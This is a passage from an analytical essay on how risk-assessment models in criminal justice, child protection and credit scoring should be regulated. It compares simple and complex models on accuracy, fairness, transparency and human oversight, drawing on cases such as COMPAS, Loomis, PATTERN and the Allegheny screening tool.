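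The difference remains with a higher cut-off. Some critics also thought ProPublica's original cut-off was too low, because it counted medium scores as flags. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

ProPublica's data mistakenly included some people whom the county had scored too late for a full two-year follow-up, but only if they had reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But with the corrected reoffending rate and ProPublica's overall error rates, only about 52% of flags would be right, compared with 61% in the original data.

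### An identity that binds every model

Both sides were describing the same people and the same flags, and both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. For any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the false negative rate.

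Suppose a risk score is applied to two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 35% of the reoffenders. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the score correctly flags 325 of them. Those 325 are 60% of all flags, so the score also wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, the score correctly flags 195 of them and wrongly flags 130 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 19%.

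This calculation uses only the numbers of flagged and unflagged people who did and did not reoffend, so it applies equally to a points table, a neural network and a judge's guess. With any of them, if 60% of flags must still be correct, the only way to lower the first group's false positive rate to 19% is to miss 72% of its reoffenders instead of 35%.

A more accurate model would make the trade-off less severe. If 80% of the people flagged went on to reoffend and the score missed only 20% of reoffenders, the two groups' false positive rates would be 20% and 9%. The gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 11, although the first group's rate would still be 2.3 times the second's. Only a perfect score would remove the gap. A more complex model could therefore reduce the unfairness if it were much more accurate.

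The identity also shows how much of the gap in Broward County comes from different reoffending rates. The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. If COMPAS's flags had been equally reliable for both groups and it had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the ratio would have been about 1.6. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, which more than offset the slightly greater reliability of its flags for Black defendants. Such a difference in the share flagged tends to occur when a court applies one cut-off to two groups and one has higher scores on average.

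A very simple model can produce the same pattern. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a model that used only age had a similar disparity. A law that exempted the age-only model because anyone can read it would leave this disparity unexamined.

The measured reoffending rate, p, is based on arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black residents for the same conduct, a model will learn that difference whether it has two inputs or 2,000.

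Chouldechova also calculates how the gap can affect people. If every flag adds the same penalty, the difference between two groups' average penalties is that penalty multiplied by the difference in how often they are flagged. Suppose a flag in Broward County added 30 days in jail. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the gap in false positive rates is about 21 percentage points, so Black defendants would spend 6.4 more days in jail on average than white defendants. If a flag led only to a text message with the hearing date, the same gap would do them almost no harm. This supports a stakes-based rule, since the harm from the disparity depends on how the court responds to a flag.

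### Two facts against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, of Dartmouth College, tested whether COMPAS's apparent complexity made its predictions more accurate. They showed people recruited online short descriptions of real Broward County defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the participants' median accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants. COMPAS was not significantly more accurate than the participants' majority answer for each defendant.

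They also fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts in the descriptions. It was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A regression with only two facts, age and number of previous convictions, did almost exactly as well as COMPAS and had similar racial disparities.

equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested the two-fact formula on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. That is a serious worry for a model with hundreds of adjustable parts, but a regression with two inputs has only three numbers to fit, and several thousand cases are plenty for that. A better objection is that their formula had a home advantage. They fitted it to defendants in Broward County, whereas COMPAS seems to have been developed for people on parole, and the county applied it to people awaiting trial.

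The company's other objection, that COMPAS has six inputs, matters more here. If so, Dressel and Farid compared a two-input formula with a six-input one. Their result is good evidence that a court can do without most of the questionnaire. It is very weak evidence about neural networks or tree ensembles, although people often cite it as proof that simple models match complex ones.

*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, criticized the comparison with laypeople too, arguing that the participants had an unfair advantage over judges. The participants saw only facts that predict reoffending, while judges also hear a lot of information that doesn't help them predict it. The participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do.

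Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these suspicions with 645 participants and four sets of cases. They told some participants the outcome after each answer and told others nothing. The two sets of cases from Broward County gave these accuracy rates:

| Outcome to predict | People, told outcomes | People, not told | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
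|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of cases) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New violent arrest (11% of cases) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

People nearly matched the formulas when about half the defendants reoffended. They did much worse with violent crime, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare it was. The 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would be about as accurate.

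Comparing how well people and formulas rank defendants is therefore more informative. In another set of cases, where 9% of people returned to prison, Lin and colleagues gave participants 10 more facts about each person, such as employment and drinking. The half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for rankings by an existing tool, the LSI-R, and 80% for rankings by the researchers' own logistic regression.

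Formulas can therefore beat people by a clear margin, especially when there are many factors to weigh and people get no feedback on their predictions. The formula that did best was a logistic regression, so an agency doesn't need a sophisticated model to get that benefit.

### Regressions and tree ensembles on the same records

Researchers have to fit several kinds of model to the same cases to find out whether technique matters. Wang, Han and colleagues did this with 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of reoffending, such as violent and property crime, over both six months and two years, making 12 tasks in each place.

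In Broward County, no technique was consistently best. Regressions predicted better than the tree ensembles on some of the two-year tasks and worse on others. The largest gap between techniques on those tasks was 5.1 percentage points of AUC, for property crime, but that result is based on fewer than 200 offenders, only 9% of the sample.

Kentucky's much larger dataset gave flexible models a better chance. XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, narrowly came first on all 12 tasks. In predicting reoffending over two years, the best interpretable models trailed it by 0.7 to 0.9 points of AUC. One point means one more correctly ranked pair in 100.

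One of the readable models for Kentucky is a points table with three rows. It gives a defendant one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. Totals of zero, one, two and three correspond to a 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% chance of reoffending within two years. Such extreme simplicity made predictions only slightly worse. These short tables did somewhat worse than the other readable models, and the PSA beat the Kentucky table by 0.3 points on general reoffending over two years.

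The study divides models by readability, which differs slightly from the line European banks and actuaries want. Wang, Han and colleagues put some logistic regressions in the unreadable group because they had too many terms for anyone to follow. An exemption for GLMs would cover those regressions but would not, on its own, cover the best readable models, which add up a curve for each fact and sometimes include a few interactions.

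Where a model was fitted made a bigger difference than which technique it used. When Wang, Han and colleagues fitted their regressions and tree ensembles in Kentucky and tested them in Broward County, the AUC for general reoffending over two years was 3.5 to 6.0 points lower than for models fitted in Broward. When they fitted models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky, the AUC was 5.1 to 8.6 points lower than for models fitted in Kentucky, and the readable models lost as much as 12. Different record-keeping may explain part of the drop, because the Kentucky data counted only charges that led to convictions. Even so, a court that adopts a score from elsewhere without testing it locally probably risks more than a court that chooses the wrong technique. The PSA itself was poorly calibrated at its higher scores in Kentucky, where people with the same score reoffended at different rates depending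 on their group.

Studies from other countries mostly agree. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies that used machine learning to forecast reoffending. A generalized linear model (GLM) performed best in five of the seven studies that tried one, random forests in three of seven, and neural networks in one of six. These counts don't show the margins, so a GLM could have won narrowly and lost badly. The studies also range in size from 204 people to about 160,000.

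Verrey and colleagues nevertheless write that machine learning vastly outperforms traditional risk assessment, and that their own models, built on UK police records, surpass earlier tools. This conflicts less with their review than it seems to, because they count generalized linear models as machine learning. Fitting weights to good local data instead of picking them by hand may improve predictions a lot, even if replacing a regression with a neural network improves them very little.

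The Fragile Families Challenge, reported by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, found a similar limit outside criminal justice. In the challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families, going back to each child's birth, and could use any technique. For all six outcomes, which included school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job, the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a regression that used four variables. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation between families.

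A few thousand families may be too few for a flexible model to outperform a simple one, and none of the six outcomes was an arrest, so the results may not apply to reoffending. But a poor choice of technique is a less likely explanation for the weak results, because 160 teams were competing to make the best predictions. It seems more likely that the data did not contain much more information about the children's futures, or that chance plays a large part in them.

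### Newer models

Most of these comparisons predate recent progress in AI, so their finding of parity could be out of date. Newer models, either general-purpose language models or models designed for tables of data, might outperform simple ones.

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave the descriptions from Dressel and Farid's experiment to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. None was more accurate than COMPAS or the laypeople, although on average they came within two percentage points of COMPAS without any training for the task.

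Their mistakes differed, though. COMPAS and the laypeople predicted reoffending about as often as it happened, while all three language models predicted it too often. The models' overestimates were largest for Hispanic defendants, followed by white and then Black defendants. Instruments with nearly the same accuracy can therefore lead courts to jail different people.

Those three models are far behind today's best. A stronger model might judge the descriptions better, but they contain only a few facts about age and criminal record, which limits how well any model can predict from them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a test on defendants whose cases went to different judges. Once the analysis included the facts already on file, the language model's predictions did not help explain who reoffended. None of those facts was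 notably predictive in that dataset either, so this was a hard test for any method.

Models designed for tables are more promising. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) contrasts general language models, which do poorly on tables, with purpose-built models such as TabPFN, which do very well. In lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the newest version, TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764 at predicting default, compared with 0.750 for the best tree ensemble. It is unclear whether courts would see a similar gain, but even a gain of 1.4 points would be much smaller than the losses Wang, Han and colleagues found when they moved models between Florida and Kentucky.

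The largest recent improvement came from new data. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,631 residents of low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest. As part of their therapy, the residents wrote each other short notes that praised good behaviour or corrected bad behaviour. Facts known before entry predicted a return to prison within three years barely better than chance (AUC just above 0.5). Adding information that a language model extracted from about 200,000 notes raised the AUC to between 0.70 and 0.72.

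That gain would be important in practice, but it isn't a fair comparison of the techniques, because the simpler model never saw the notes. In one version, the language model only turned the notes into numbers, and a form of logistic regression made the prediction. With ordinary criminal records, complex and simple models probably still predict about equally well, but a complex model may do better where it can use material that a points table cannot.

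### Risks that an accuracy figure leaves out

If a points table and a tree ensemble are about equally accurate, and a court uses them for the same decision with similar cut-offs, the court will jail roughly the same number of people by mistake with either one. That is a strong reason not to exempt the points table from oversight, though the tree ensemble may still need additional checks.

A flexible model can learn chance patterns in the data it was fitted to, a problem called overfitting. The usual safeguard is to have enough cases of the outcome for each input. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) applies guidelines under which a regression needs more than 10 cases per input and a more sophisticated method needs more than 20. With 100 violent offences in the data, a developer could use about 10 inputs in a regression but only about five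 in a neural network.

Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed 38 studies covering 40 black-box models for predicting violence. Only six models met the standard of 20 cases per input, and 20 had fewer than 10. The developers reported AUCs of up to 0.99, but only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period. The reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their methods could distort the reported accuracy. They recommend black-box methods only for highly complex data.

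They did not review regressions in the same way, so we cannot conclude from their figures that simple tools are sounder, and there is some reason to doubt it. ProPublica cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 risk assessment tools in the United States. For most of the tools, only one or two American studies had checked whether the tool worked, and its own developers had often carried them out.

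Language models' predictions can also change in response to information that should not matter. Mallari and colleagues attached a photograph to each description, chosen only to match the defendant's demographics. The models became more accurate, which the researchers found unsettling because the models did not seem to be using the content of the pictures. In another test, the researchers told the models to ignore protected characteristics such as race and to treat discrimination as illegal. In some cases, the number of defendants predicted to reoffend then fell sharply. A points table does not take photographs or written instructions as input, so it does not need to be tested for these effects.

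If residents of a therapeutic facility learn that their notes affect a risk score, they may stop writing honestly, which would damage both the therapy and the prediction. Nath and colleagues suggest using such scores to direct extra help to people at higher risk, in which case residents may have little to fear. They would have much more reason to be careful if a parole board used the same score to keep people locked up.

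Supporters of technique-based rules can also cite this parity. If a tree ensemble improves the AUC by less than one point, a court loses very little accuracy when extra duties make the ensemble too expensive to use. This is a reasonable argument for making complex models meet additional tests, at least where they work from ordinary criminal records. It does not justify exempting simple models, whose mistakes harm defendants just as much.

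The additional tests would also have to follow the data through the whole system, as the European Central Bank already acknowledges. One version of Nath and colleagues' method ends in a logistic regression, so an inspector who looked only at the last step would find a generalized linear model.

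## Is a simple model open to inspection?

The best reason to treat regressions more leniently is that people can read them and find their mistakes. But three obstacles can stop a defendant, a loan applicant or an inspector from checking a score. The mathematics may be too complicated for anyone to follow, the owner may keep the formula secret, or the data, code or documentation needed to check it may be missing or wrong.

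The choice of technique affects only how hard the mathematics is to read. If a vendor published an ensemble of 500 decision trees with 16 endpoints each, a defendant's lawyer would have 8,000 endpoints to read, and each score would combine 500 of them. A points table with nine rows is much easier to read, but the lawyer must still be allowed to see it. Even then, the table doesn't show whether the developers counted past convictions correctly when they set the points.

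### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

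Loomis could see bar charts of his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, including his 12 previous arrests. He could not see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared him with other men.

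Loomis argued that all this violated his right to due process, which includes being sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

The justices did not make Northpointe disclose the formula, but they limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders, that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and that its developers did not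 design it for sentencing.

This warning is a weak substitute for disclosure, since it tells a judge that a score may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much. Loomis's own report already warned that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor relied on them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. (The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight.)

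Complicated mathematics may not have been what kept Loomis from inspecting COMPAS. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe has since described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. If so, a law that exempted regressions because people can read them would have exempted COMPAS, even though Loomis was not allowed to read it.

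### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

Two years after the judgment, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out Northpointe's formula from the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The company's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three subscales, but leaves out the weights. Each subscale combines the answers to several questions.

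According to the guide, only the two ages can lower a score. The lowest scores at any given age should therefore belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers to everything else. Plotted against age, those lowest scores form a line that bends, whereas a simple weighted sum would produce a straight one. On the general reoffending scale, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

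The researchers could recover little else.

| Part of COMPAS | Score that uses it | Questions the researchers could answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Both | Known for everyone | Apparently recovered |
| History of violence | Violence | 8 of 9 | Roughly estimated |
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 | Not recovered |
| History of noncompliance | Violence | 3 of 5 | Not recovered |
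| Work and education | Both | 0 of 12 | Not recovered |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 | Not recovered |

The criminal involvement row is surprising because the researchers had data for every question. They couldn't tell whether COMPAS gives a criminal record little weight or their records differed from the county's. Northpointe later said that it counts arrests, not charges, and the pattern became somewhat clearer when Rudin and colleagues recalculated using arrests.

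Northpointe also replied that the equation in its guide was only an informal description. But others, including ProPublica, had relied on the same assumption that age has a straight-line effect. ProPublica used it in a regression and concluded that Black defendants received higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal record. Because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, getting the effect of age wrong could make race look more important than it was. ProPublica's false positive rates don't depend on this assumption, since it obtained them by counting.

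The reconstruction also rests on assumptions that only Northpointe can confirm. In 2020 the researchers and the company were still arguing about how the model, which may be a short regression, used a single input, age. Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe was by then trying to patent the model, and a patent would make it public.

### Mistakes in the answers

Secrecy also makes it harder to correct a typing error. Suppose 1% of the answers on a form are wrong and errors occur independently. About 75% of forms with 137 questions, the length of the COMPAS questionnaire, would contain at least one error. The violence score uses at most 26 of those questions, so at most 23% of forms would contain an error that could affect it. (Northpointe's claim that its risk score has six inputs may be compatible with this, since one input can combine several questions.) With nine facts, as in the PSA,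 the figure would be 9%. Simple tools have this advantage because they use few inputs, and a tree ensemble with nine inputs would share it.

A parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only afterwards and, according to Rudin and colleagues, could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Knowing which answer was wrong was not enough, which is a serious problem for the Wisconsin court's reasoning. With a public points table, he could have quickly recalculated his score with the correct answer.

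A simple table doesn't prevent such errors. In California, somebody entered far too short a criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. Defendants have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, so giving them access to the formula will not catch errors of this kind, and somebody else has to check the records.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

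EU law entitles people to an explanation, as well as a warning, when a decision counts as automated. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic facts equal weight, but claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

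The score the agency disclosed to CK suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. If the agency really did give every fact equal weight, its formula was about as simple as a formula can be, but that did not help her find out what had gone wrong.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included CK's own data, the formula, the value given to each of her facts, and the ranges within which different facts receive the same value. It also included scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could test whether the explanation was true.

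In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so sending someone a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough.

A lender can't meet this duty just by saying that its model is a regression, but a regression makes the duty easier to meet. The invented online lender could tell its applicant that her estimated risk was 23%, that the cut-off was 20%, and that without the missed payment her risk would have been 11%. A lender could calculate the same comparison with a tree ensemble, but the result would be a weaker guide to how the model treats other applicants.

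Trade secrecy alone no longer decides whether a model can be inspected. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, notes that courts and authorities can obtain the secret information and weigh the company's interests against the person's rights. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes that rule as illegal under EU law. A judge can therefore examine a formula even if the applicant never sees it. Northpointe says the agencies that use COMPAS have full access to its scoring logic, but the judge in Loomis's case could see no more of it than Loomis could.

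The European right has a large gap because it depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, and therefore on how much of the decision is automated. Since the SCHUFA ruling, it can cover a score that nearly always determines the result. But a similar rule would probably not help a defendant whose judge is free to disregard the score, however much the score influenced the judge.

### A public points table with errors in it

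The US Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a tool whose formula anyone can read. Congress ordered it in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Justice Department released it in July 2019. Only prisoners whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can use credits from prison programmes to leave early, according to WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022).

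The developers used records of about 223,000 people released between 2009 and 2015. They chose and weighted the factors with boosted regression, a machine-learning method that builds a model in many small steps, and converted the results into whole-number points. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the 15 factors and all their points.

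On the scale for general reoffending by men, a 35-year-old gets 21 points for his age and might get 16 for his criminal history. Suppose he also has an untreated drug problem, which adds no points, and no other factor applies. His total of 37 puts him in the medium category, which runs from 31 to 43. If he finishes high school in prison and completes two programmes, he loses 8 points and drops into the low category. He can work this out himself, and Prison Legal News' *The U.S. Department of Justice Creates Risk Assessment Tool* describes an online calculator that does it for him.

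PATTERN nevertheless contained many mistakes. In August 2020 the Justice Department hired two independent consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, who examined the data, code and documentation. They found that two factors were assigned the wrong points, one of them on two scales. On the scale for violent reoffending by women, for instance, the points for criminal history were double what they should have been. One published cut-off was also wrong.

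Other errors came from how the developers prepared the data. They used people's age at release, while prison staff score age at the time of the assessment. They counted participation in programmes instead of completion, and counted every day of work in the prison industries as a separate programme. Mistakes like these can also distort the weights of the other factors, because a regression estimates all the weights together.

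When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 14,170 of the 130,669 people then in custody (11%) moved to a different risk category. Only 5,478 of them crossed the line between low and medium risk, which determines whether someone meets the risk condition for early release. Of these, 2,893 would now meet the condition and 2,585 no longer would. The Justice Department said the errors had not yet deprived anyone of credits, because the pandemic had stopped most programmes. But the Bureau had also used the scores as one factor in choosing prisoners for home confinement during the pandemic.

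The Department took longer to correct the errors than the consultants took to find them. In the first version of the January 2021 report, the Department promised to reassess all 14,170 people. A later version reduced this to 1,745, the number whose category changed when the Bureau corrected the wrong points and cut-off but kept the old weights. In January 2022, WUNC reported that about 14,000 people had still ended up in the wrong categories. In April, Michigan Public (2022) reported that a new version of PATTERN would follow in early May, and that the Department expected it to "neither exacerbate nor solve" the tool's racial disparities.

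PATTERN was readable and still misclassified people. It is also good evidence for openness, although publishing the points probably did not expose the errors. A prisoner who added up his points from a table with wrong values would have reached the same wrong total as the Bureau. The consultants found the errors because they could compare the table with the data and the code, and they had access because the First Step Act requires a public review every year. The National Institute of Justice has since published a fourth review.

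Publication also helped because people can object to what a tool counts even without access to its code. After the first release, public comments led the Department to remove two items that people believed made racial disparities worse, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*.

### People who can see the formula and miss the mistake

Supporters of simple models also hope that users will notice when a score is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear regression. Some saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everybody saw the same flats, and the predictions were almost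 always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. They were no more likely to follow its advice on ordinary flats, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

The more important test used an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, the results for a less unusual flat with two bathrooms were less clear.

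Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, participants were told that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A court could easily copy both methods by asking judges for a provisional view before they see a score and by marking cases unlike those in the tool's data.

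In a later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for bicycles with help from a model. Those who had seen how the model worked made errors about 6% smaller on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people would notice when the model gets an unusual case badly wrong.

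None of these participants were judges, and a judge who handles bail every day may recognise an unusual case. Judges can also use the weights in a way the experiments did not test. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who doesn't know how much age or past crimes already count towards a score can't sensibly adjust it for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a busy official to find errors just because the formula is visible.

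An auditor is in a better position, with instructions to look for faults and time to study the formula. The consultants who reviewed PATTERN had both, as well as the data and the code, because Congress had required the review. No such law applied to COMPAS in Wisconsin, so Northpointe could keep even a regression secret. Exempting regressions from documentation and audit would remove those requirements from the models that auditors can check most easily.

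## How far do scores steer the people who make the final decision?

An autonomy-based rule regulates a score more lightly when a person makes the final decision. This makes sense only if that person can recognise a bad score and is willing to override it. The volunteers who estimated the prices of New York flats often failed to correct the model. Child-protection workers and judges are a better test because, unlike the volunteers, they are trained and make decisions about real families and defendants.

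### A hotline in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. When someone reports a child to the hotline, state staff first sort the report. The law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The other reports, about 85% of those in the study, mostly concern neglect. For these, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family.

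Before 2016, screeners could look a family up in a county database that links records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other services. They had little guidance on how to use what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners didn't learn what later happened to the families, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died, so they had little chance to improve.

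Screeners still read the allegation and the records, and then run the AFST. The tool uses hundreds of facts about everyone named in the report, but not their race. For each child in the home, it estimates the risk that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. It converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20, each covering about a twentieth of children, and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.

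If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a screener who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval. Since late 2018, screeners have also seen a low-risk notice that recommends closing reports with low scores and no young children. They can reject that recommendation without asking anyone.

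The AFST's model has changed too. The first version predicted both removal from home and another call to the hotline, and showed whichever score was higher. The second, introduced in late 2018, predicts only removal, and the county updated it in 2019 when the available data changed. Because the second version is a lasso regression, a law that exempted GLMs would probably exempt it, although nobody could work through its hundreds of inputs by hand.

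The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Caseworkers recommend removal and a court decides on it, so the tool partly predicts what officials will do. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score less accurately, as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". If nobody notices that a child is being abused, that child appears in the data as safe.

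The county argues that the alternative to the tool is worse. According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, Erin Dalton, who runs the county's Department of Human Services, says nobody should have to make about 15,000 of these decisions a year with such poor information.

### The months when the scores were wrong

For part of the tool's first year and a half, a fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros where a family had a history, which would usually make the family look safer than it was. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, recalculating the correct scores and comparing them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the screener had a real choice.

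The tool changed which reports screeners investigated, though they investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction. Among families whose correct score called for the high-risk default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But the screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings suggest these were good choices. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

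Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only at the top of the scale. When the screen wrongly showed the high-risk default, screeners still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with that label. Some of the 57% would have been investigated anyway. But screeners gave less protection to families whom a bad score wrongly made look dangerous, and those families need it most.

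Screeners also may not have recognised the wrong scores as wrong. They may have given the call and the records more weight than the score. Among families whose correct score called for the default, screeners investigated a similar share whether the displayed score was high or far too low. That makes it hard to explain why the share investigated rose so sharply in the month the tool arrived. The tool may have made screeners go through the records more carefully, whatever score it displayed.

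De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Screeners could still look at the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not, and they had learned the job before there was a score. Someone hired in 2020 would not have had that experience, so the result may not last as experienced staff leave. The screeners also saw no explanation of the score. An explanation might have exposed the missing history, or it might have led them to think they didn't need to check the records.

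When a screener makes a good decision despite a bad score, the tool is still faulty. The fault lasted for months, and screeners don't seem to have been the ones who found it.

### Racial gaps under workers and under the score

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although 13.5% of residents are Black. Critics feared that the AFST would make this imbalance worse. For a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of screening decisions and interviewed screeners. They calculated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and sent investigators to about as many families as the screeners did. According to an Associated Press investigation, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the reported Black children, compared with about half of all other reported children.

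Cheng and colleagues put the gap between Black and white children at 20 percentage points under the score alone and 9 points under the screeners' actual decisions. When the county sent them updated data in April 2022, they repeated the analysis and the main finding held.

In the interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the tool leaves out. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, gives an example. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine and a one-year-old left alone. The parents' records showed past drug problems, which a score built from old records would reflect. But when the agency sent someone to look, the house was clean, which such a score would miss. The mother had been sober for a year and was at home full time, and the father was working, although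 he said he was using again.

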